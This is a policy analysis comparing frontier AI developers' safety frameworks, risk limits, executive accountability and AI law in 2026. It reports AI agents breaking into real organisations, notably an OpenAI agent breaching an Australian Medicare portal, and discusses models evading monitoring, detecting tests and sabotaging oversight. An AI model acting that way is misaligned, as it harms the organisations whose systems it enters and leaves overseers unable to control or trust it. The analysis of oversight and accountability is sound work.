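Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published frontier safety policies, documents that explain how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models. None of the five gives a figure like the 1 in 50,000 a year in the sample statement. Anthropic describes the risk from its models with words such as "low", and OpenAI promises to keep risk at "acceptable levels". xAI does set numerical limits, but they apply to how often its models misbehave in tests.

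### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level would need to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic made this commitment without ever saying what probability of catastrophe it considered acceptable.

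The early policy also contained a numerical safety margin. Anthropic's tests had to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in training methods. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support one. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admits that one set of tests was not designed to show this margin.

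Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* with a complete rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026 and had revised it four times by 8 July. Version 3.4 (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The recommendation on misalignment applies to any developer whose AI systems have wide access to sensitive assets and could plausibly sabotage them. The developer should make "a strong argument" that its systems will not commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". At first it might argue that its models are too limited to do this. As the models improve, it would need evidence from monitoring, from restrictions on what models can do inside the company,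 and from tests of whether they tend to deceive people.

Anthropic's own plan is more modest. The company will publish regular Risk Reports describing its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It also expects to meet the industry-wide recommendation but doesn't guarantee it, partly because future models may be able to detect and manipulate its tests.

Suppose that in 2027 Anthropic builds a model able to do the work of its entire research staff, and cannot make the strong argument for it. Its obligations then depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that none of them will soon have a comparable model, it must delay until it can make the argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as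 theirs. But neither commitment applies if one competitor is close behind and careless, which is probably the most likely case with several companies at the frontier. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it would be free to continue.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic argues that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that pauses alone could make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

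The argument works only if a pause has a fairly large effect on rivals. In the previous section's example, five developers each contributed a 1 in 50,000 chance of catastrophe a year, for a total of 1 in 10,000. If one of them pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 1 in 12,500. The pause increases the total only if the other four raise their own risk in response by more than a quarter on average, to an average above 1 in 40,000. That could happen if the paused company's customers moved to a reckless rival and paid for its next training run. But the policy contains no estimate of how rivals would respond.

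Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. A commitment to pause is most valuable when pausing is hard, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitment in 2023. A commitment that the company can withdraw because competitors are still racing offers little protection in the circumstances it was meant for.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". He has a good case that Anthropic did not break the policy's written rules. The critics have the better case about what outsiders could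 reasonably have expected, since few people would read a promise to pause as one that ends when competition gets difficult.

The timing is also grounds for suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the main misalignment risks. When a company changes a rule just as it starts to matter, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is fixing a real flaw or making a convenient change, as with JPMorgan's new risk model.

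### What "low" means in a Risk Report

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and it promises to acknowledge when that risk is significant in absolute terms, even if other developers' models pose as much. Anthropic has said the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but it gives its overall ratings in words rather than numbers.

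| Report | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | "Very low" |
| August 2026 | "Low" |

The pilot's wording comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the company's summer 2025 models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the change from February to August.

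Nobody outside the company can tell how large that change was. The risk might have risen from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, or from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The difference matters because Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence.

The policy also attaches no fixed consequence to a worse rating. Anthropic kept developing and releasing models after the August report, so it evidently accepts a misalignment risk that it calls "low". If it concluded that the industry's systems posed a high risk, but justified continuing partly because its own marginal risk was small, the policy would not require it to stop. It would have to publish a comparison with its rivals, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it had done to warn the public. If the comparison played a major role in the decision, its board would also have to approve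 the report.

Anthropic must also explain in each report whether "we believe the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". In February 2026 it devoted about four pages to the benefits of its existence as a frontier company, including promoting especially beneficial uses of AI, making safety practices practical and informing the world about the technology. The overall comparison of risks and benefits took up less than a page. A longer comparison would still not let readers check whether the benefits outweigh the risk, because Anthropic describes the risk with an adjective rather than a number and the benefits have no common measure.

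Some of the evidence behind the ratings is thin. In February Anthropic concluded that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the company's models already scored near the top of most relevant tests. Anthropic's earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons depended on classifiers that block dangerous requests. The company revised that rating after it discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers.

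The 186-page August report covers a model that Anthropic was using internally and had not released. This is valuable because a misaligned model could do much of its damage inside the company, by tampering with its successors or with the evidence about their safety. But the report describes the company's models as of 15 July, which already seemed long ago to Zvi Mowshowitz when he reviewed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Nine days after that date, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real organisations. A Risk Report may include later events, but Anthropic doesn't promise a complete account of them.

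### OpenAI's "acceptable" risk

OpenAI uses two definitions of severe harm. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that could help an attacker kill 500 people would therefore meet only the newer definition. OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach.

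Both definitions quantify severity but not likelihood. OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. It then compares its models with three tiers of capability for each danger. In the second tier for loss of control, a model can do long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. In the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably detect whether it is evading human control.

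These tiers describe what a model could do if it tried, so a third-tier model that almost never tries to escape might be safer than a second-tier model that tries every week. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels" until further safeguards bring the risk down. Readers cannot work out from the framework when a model would fail to meet this standard. OpenAI's decision about whether a model has reached a threshold "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Such a judgment can account for problems that a single test would miss, such as a model that behaves well because it recognises the test, but no particular set of results obliges OpenAI to withhold a model.

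OpenAI has partly made up for this by treating a model as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. It must also write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. If OpenAI published these explanations in full, outsiders could work out its risk limits, at least roughly.

The framework also leaves out most internal use of OpenAI's models. It covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, when a model might get around the mechanisms that oversee it.

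### What OpenAI did when its models became more dangerous

OpenAI's decisions in the summer and autumn of 2026 give a better idea of how much risk it will tolerate. In August it announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Its models had also recently broken into Hugging Face. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also said that it needed a broader approach than the current framework and would rework the framework.

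On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical, the highest level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching Critical did not rule out a release, and OpenAI described the stronger safeguards Astra would need.

These delays are evidence that a company can restrain itself without a numerical limit. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. But OpenAI decided for itself when the danger was serious enough to stop and what evidence would be enough to restart, so outsiders could not have predicted either decision from its policies.

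One of OpenAI's new rules is much more definite. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts three teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to continue. At Credit Suisse, by contrast, Archegos kept trading for months while the bank discussed what to do.

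On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each increase in capability brings complications that make them harder to write for AI than for aircraft. It was still working on a framework to turn the guidelines into rules.

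A safety case needs a standard to meet. An aircraft maker that has to show fewer than one failure per billion flight hours knows when its argument has succeeded. If an AI developer has to show only that its training run is "safe enough", two reviewers could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the run passes.

By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. It could also stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That figure would make a good key control indicator because an outside tester could time it, but it doesn't measure how likely the monitors are to notice a problem.

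### A shared limit without a number

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for all frontier developers to accept limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them as saying that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Like a bank's "zero appetite" for money laundering, this position needs a measurable boundary before anyone can enforce it.

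OpenAI suggests basing the boundary on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, and lower scores mean better predictions. Companies could agree not to go below a certain score without showing that their safeguards are good enough, and change that score as safety methods improve.

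Perplexity would be easy to measure and hard to dispute if everyone used the same unseen text. But a perplexity score would be a capability threshold rather than a risk limit. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is closer to the risk itself.

Altman and Brockman's OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, presents their proposal as a starting point. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) was harsher, calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits in a piece with the same title. That goes too far, since a limit can move and still stop a company that lacks the required safeguards, although the proposal can't stop any company until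 somebody sets the first limit.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. For misalignment, a model reaches a critical level when it has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company can no longer rule out the model seriously undermining human control. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, the company must make a case that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, but the framework does not give a number for how much is enough.

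Google DeepMind also recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, and says that whether it adopts them may depend on other developers. It took this position a year before Anthropic's rewrite. Its reasoning, similar to Anthropic's, is that some safeguards do little good if a rival's equally dangerous model lacks them.

In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta described particular catastrophes and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to cause one. If it would, and Meta could not reduce the risk, the company would stop development. If the model would significantly help an attacker without uniquely enabling the catastrophe, Meta would not release it. Because this rule starts with outcomes, it is closer to a risk limit than a rule based on test scores. It also concerns marginal risk, so a catastrophe that attackers could already cause with a rival's model might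 no longer count. Meta's list covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but left out misalignment.

### xAI's numbers

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 sets two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether pressure makes a model contradict its previously measured beliefs.

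Anyone with the same test questions can check these limits, unlike Anthropic's "low" or OpenAI's "acceptable". But both limits apply only to how a model behaves in a test, and the probability of harm also depends on many other factors.

Suppose a model answers exactly 1 in 20 restricted queries, just over xAI's limit. If 200 people a year each make one serious request for help with a weapon, about ten will get an answer. If 1 in 1,000 of those who get an answer causes a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 1%. If instead only two people ask, and 1 in 100,000 of those who get an answer causes a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 1 in a million. The risk differs 10,000-fold between the two cases even though the model answers the same share of queries.

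The limit is also a poor measure of the risk from determined attackers, who can rephrase a question. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, a person who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting an answer, and a person who tried 60 times would have about a 95% chance. A developer could reduce this risk by banning people who keep asking, but that would not improve its test result.

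xAI's limit on dishonesty is the closest any of these companies comes to a number for misalignment, but it is so loose that a model that lied in 49% of the pressured situations would pass. Even a strict limit would not rule out misalignment, because a model might be honest on MASK and still sabotage code when it expected nobody to check. In this report's terms, the answer rate is a key control indicator and the dishonesty rate is a key risk indicator. They could support a risk limit if xAI published a risk model connecting them to the chance of a catastrophe.

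Other developers' numbers have usually measured capability. The coding start-up Magic, for instance, said in 2024 that it would begin a full programme of tests for dangerous abilities once its models scored above 50% on a programming benchmark. A threshold like this specifies when a company will start testing for danger, but not how much danger it will accept.

### How the policies score

The most detailed comparison is the December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. A policy that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median developer's score. A typical developer could therefore improve its policy greatly by adopting practices that other developers already use.

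Copying each other's policies would help developers less with defining a risk limit, because every policy scored below 25% on that. Even xAI's figures meet only part of the standard, which also requires tying them to a likelihood and severity of harm.

The scores depend on what the assessors consider good practice, and their criteria reward explicit limits. A company that avoids numbers because it thinks the estimates are worthless loses marks even if it is right. The assessors also scored documents, not how safely the companies behaved, so OpenAI's pauses in 2026 would not raise its score unless it wrote the rules behind them into its policy.

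The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic would probably gain marks for disclosure through its regular Risk Reports and lose some for making its duty to pause depend on competitors, because a limit that applies only in certain market conditions is weaker than one that always applies.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI allows for competition. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, it may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first announce the change and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. A bank, by contrast, must meet the same legal minimum for capital however recklessly its competitors lend.

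The table uses the 2025 policies of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

| Developer | Form of limit | Numbers | If a model exceeds the limit | Can rivals' conduct relax it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ratings such as "low", and a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained | None for the chance of catastrophe | Must delay a highly capable model only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safeguards | Yes: a close, careless rival removes the duty to delay |
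| OpenAI | Capability tiers and "acceptable" residual risk | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage for severity, none for likelihood | No deployment until further safeguards reduce the risk | Yes, on the conditions in the Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels, and a case that safeguards are adequate | None for the chance of catastrophe | No release until the company accepts the case | Yes, for some safeguards |
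| Meta | Whether a model "uniquely" enables a listed catastrophe | None for the chance of catastrophe | Stops development or withholds release, depending on the risk | Partly: what rivals already offer can reduce the risk that counts |
| xAI | Pass marks in tests of behaviour | Under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered, under 1 in 2 dishonest on MASK | The model fails xAI's condition for deployment | No stated rule |

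## Who answers for catastrophic risk inside AI companies, and what does the law require?

When a company promises only to keep risk "low" or "acceptable", whoever decides what counts as low or acceptable effectively sets the limit. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other official make that decision together, and at OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes it. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI rely on committees or on senior staff whom their policies do not name. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York impose fines on companies, but none lets a regulator fine or ban an executive for accepting too much catastrophic risk.

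### Who decides at each developer

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it. Under Anthropic's policy, these two make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or release as a result. The procedure does not cover what happens if they disagree.

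The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect most of its directors. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if a comparison with other developers' risks plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This adds a check on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, which is the easiest argument to abuse. But the two executives can avoid needing this approval by concluding that the risk is low in absolute terms.

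Among AI developers' roles, the Responsible Scaling Officer's comes closest to having a banker's statement of responsibilities. The officer approves decisions to train or release models, makes sure the safety work has enough resources, checks major contracts against the policy, and handles reports that staff have broken it. The officer also interprets the policy in doubtful cases and can propose changes to it. A bank would try to separate some of these jobs, because a person who wants to approve a model has a reason to interpret the rules generously.

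Anthropic has some protection against this. Staff can report a breach to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a director. Every quarter, the board receives a summary of all reports. About once a year, outsiders check whether Anthropic followed its procedures, though they don't focus on whether its decisions were right. In October 2024 the company announced that its co-founder Jared Kaplan held the post, though the policy's description of the job doesn't name anyone.

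OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework separates advice from decisions more clearly. A Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model and accept the residual risk. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's board, can demand information, and the board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

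OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework assigns compliance with California's statute to OpenAI OpCo LLC and compliance with the European code to OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee the risk for European purposes. The framework also lists five posts, including head of preparedness and chief compliance officer, whose holders may propose changes to it, but it does not make any of them answerable for a particular risk. A company can be fined, but penalties such as losing a bonus or being barred from the industry only work on individuals. The framework is a public summary, and the fuller version that OpenAI keeps for European regulators may assign these duties to individuals.

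Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous model go to internal councils for approval. In April 2025 the company wrote that Shane Legg, a co-founder, led its AGI Safety Council, and that Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, another executive, co-chaired its Responsibility and Safety Council. Outsiders know who led the councils, but not who would answer for a bad decision. Britain's banking commission complained about this kind of collective responsibility in banks.

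Meta's February 2025 framework leaves the final judgement to senior decision-makers without identifying them. In its 2025 framework, xAI planned to assign a "risk owner" to each main danger, including loss of control. This is the right idea, but xAI did not publish the owners' names or say whether they could stop Elon Musk, who runs the company, from releasing a model.

| Developer | Who makes the final decision | Who can overrule it | Is the decision-maker's remit written down? |
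|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, which must approve some Risk Reports along with the Trust | Yes, in most detail for the officer |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | The Foundation's board and its safety committee | Yes, for release decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | Not stated | Only for the councils |
| Meta | Senior decision-makers | Not stated | No |
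| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Only in outline, for risk owners |

None of the five policies links an executive's pay to keeping catastrophic risk within bounds or gives an outsider the power to penalise the person who decides. Anthropic's trustees come closest to having that power, because they could replace directors with others who could then dismiss the chief executive. Trustees would probably hesitate to take such a drastic step over a single doubtful release, whereas a bank regulator can choose a smaller penalty, such as a reprimand or a fine.

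### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) explains how. The Code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

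Under the Code, each company defines measurable risk tiers, explains which risks it will accept and why, and adds a safety margin. It may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. The tiers can be levels of capability, so a company can comply without stating a probability of catastrophe.

The Code is more demanding about who does what, and its scheme resembles a bank's. It sets out four jobs:

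- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees the risk.
- Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research, own it.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not run those activities.
- Internal auditors or outside assessors check that the system works.

A company that follows this scheme has to decide which executive is responsible for the risk of losing control of a model. It doesn't have to publish the name, and no regulator vets the person. Signatories also promise to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, but the Code doesn't require them to defer bonuses, as banks must.

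If something goes wrong, the European Commission can act only against the company, not against the executive who owned the risk. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine is €900 million.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the internal governance that puts it into practice, but it need not name an accountable executive. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

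This last rule gives developers a reason to be vague. Suppose a company publishes a limit of 1 in 50,000 a year, then estimates the risk from a new model at 1 in 20,000. If it goes ahead, the attorney general can compare the two numbers and see that it exceeded its limit. A second company with the same model has promised only to keep risk "acceptable", and can argue that 1 in 20,000 is acceptable. The law therefore penalises the more informative promise, although $1 million is too little to worry a company that spends billions on training.

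Under the rule, a firm that breaks a voluntary safety promise in California now also breaks the law. The British duty of responsibility likewise depends on a breach of the law by the firm. A legislature that wanted to copy the SM&CR could add a test of which executive was responsible and whether that person took reasonable steps.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows California's law. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee AI developers. The department already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to file a yearly statement about their compliance with its cybersecurity rules, signed by the highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer. The RAISE Act has no such requirement for AI developers.

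| Law | Who can be fined | Largest fine | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | The provider of the model | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | A large frontier developer | $1 million per violation | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
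| New York's RAISE Act | A large frontier developer | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | 72 hours |

### Whistleblowers and shareholders

Outsiders can hold an executive to account for a warning only if they hear about it. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a breach of the statute, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to a manager who can deal with it. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on more general laws. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

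SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and to share what it receives with officers and directors every quarter, except anyone a report accuses. This could matter more than the fines, because senior bankers escaped blame by pleading ignorance, and executives who receive these regular updates will find that harder. Anthropic has gone further than the statute in one respect, by promising not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

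Under ordinary law, prosecutors can still charge executives who commit fraud, for example, and shareholders can sue directors. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, as is OpenAI's main business. Directors there can be personally liable if they make no honest attempt to monitor a danger central to the company. In 2019 the state's supreme court let such a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The board had no system for hearing about food safety. A lower court held in 2023 that officers have a similar duty.

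These shareholder cases are a poor substitute for a regulator. The shareholders must show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that a manager failed to take reasonable steps. A board that received regular safety reports would probably win even if it then made a terrible decision. Any damages go to the company, not to the people it harmed, and insurance may cover them. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement when Boeing's directors were sued over the two 737 MAX crashes.

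### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal model that lacked the safeguards of the company's public ones, to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament. The table combines that account with Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relies partly on the Guardian's reporting.

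| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws to Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
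| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator have now been told |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. Under the European code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, it would have given a warning in mid-August. The Australian side then took nine days to pass the news to the top of government, so OpenAI did not cause all of the delay. But Services Australia had not detected the intrusion on its own, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that it might never have come to light without the company's email.

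Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September and later said Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to Bot Mutiny. Even if Altman knew about it by then, he had no duty to tell Australia, whereas the conduct rules for British banks would require a chief executive to volunteer such news to regulators.

An Australian parliamentary committee called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Called To Appear At Australian AI Probe*). OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, declined and sent Kwon, who apologised on 6 October. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," Kwon told the hearing (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He said OpenAI had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" (Information Age,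 2026, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said the company had learned to notify people even when its information was incomplete.

This plausibly explains some delay, since a review of billions of runs will produce false alarms, but it doesn't explain why the company sent its warning to a public inbox. Kwon accepted that OpenAI needed to use the right channels and reach several parts of government. He described what "we" did, without saying who decided to wait, who chose the inbox, or whether either decision reached the chief executive. At a bank under the SM&CR, investigators could have used the responsibilities map to identify whom to ask.

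No one at OpenAI is publicly known to have lost pay or a job over the delay, and Australia has not announced a fine or a charge. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law. The company did face other consequences, including an apology in front of cameras and the prospect of stricter rules.

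As Albanese acknowledged, the breach's direct effects were minor. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records. A government would probably pursue individuals harder after a disaster, so the case is weaker evidence of how one would respond then than of what the rules require. SB 53 would probably not have required a report even to California, because it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its own developer, the other main way an event could qualify, counts only if it involves a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Without a duty to notify anyone in Australia, it would have been difficult to penalise the executive responsible for the delay even under a regime like the SM&CR.

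### What governments and companies proposed in 2026

On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that don't promptly report cybersecurity incidents, block independent checks of their models, or breach mandatory safety rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told a parliamentary committee they would welcome compulsory reporting.

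The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review whose full findings it has kept secret. Some are less definite than the announcement suggested. For instance, Bot Mutiny noted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) that under the recommendation on reporting, the government would only have to "consider" making it mandatory.

Another suggestion is a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if a model it developed caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The test is similar to the one for British senior managers, but it applies to the company. A separate suggestion, criminal penalties for "egregious" breaches of the rules, could cover executives if parliament drafts it that way. Australia has required its largest banks to register accountable executives since 2018, so it would not have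 to design a registration system from scratch.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a US federal framework based on the emerging state laws, with a stronger role for CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI. The California and New York laws impose fines only on companies, so a federal version that copied them would do the same. The blueprint appeared alongside the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

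Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. A regulator with the power to block training could stop a dangerous run before it caused harm, which would reduce the need to punish anyone afterwards. But these proposals place obligations on companies, and someone inside each one would still decide what to tell the evaluators.

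The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development. A ban can remove a risk that nobody should be allowed to accept, but it does not establish who is accountable for the systems that remain legal.

Britain, which created the SM&CR, has not proposed extending it to AI developers. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" between governments. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A company could meet all four aims without naming an accountable executive.

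American legislators came closest to requiring personal certification in 2024, with California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance and to send the attorney general a yearly statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. An earlier draft would have made a false statement perjury, punishable by prison. The bill's sponsor removed that provision after the industry objected, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final bill. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no signature requirement.

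## Would personal accountability change decisions at AI companies?

An executive who has to sign a safety statement will take more care over it only if the penalty for signing a false one could exceed the gain. AI executives can make tens of millions of dollars from a launch, so fines the size of those British regulators impose on bankers would hardly matter to them. Larger penalties would probably change some decisions, provided they apply to breaches that an inspector can find before anyone gets hurt.

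### What a penalty is worth

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an executive will gain $50 million in shares and bonus if a model launches on time. The safety review is unfinished, and launching without it would break the law. If there is a 1% chance that a regulator finds out and fines her $1 million, her expected penalty is 0.01 × $1 million, or $10,000. Her gain from the launch is 5,000 times as large. Even if the regulator were certain to catch her, she would still gain $49 million after paying the fine.

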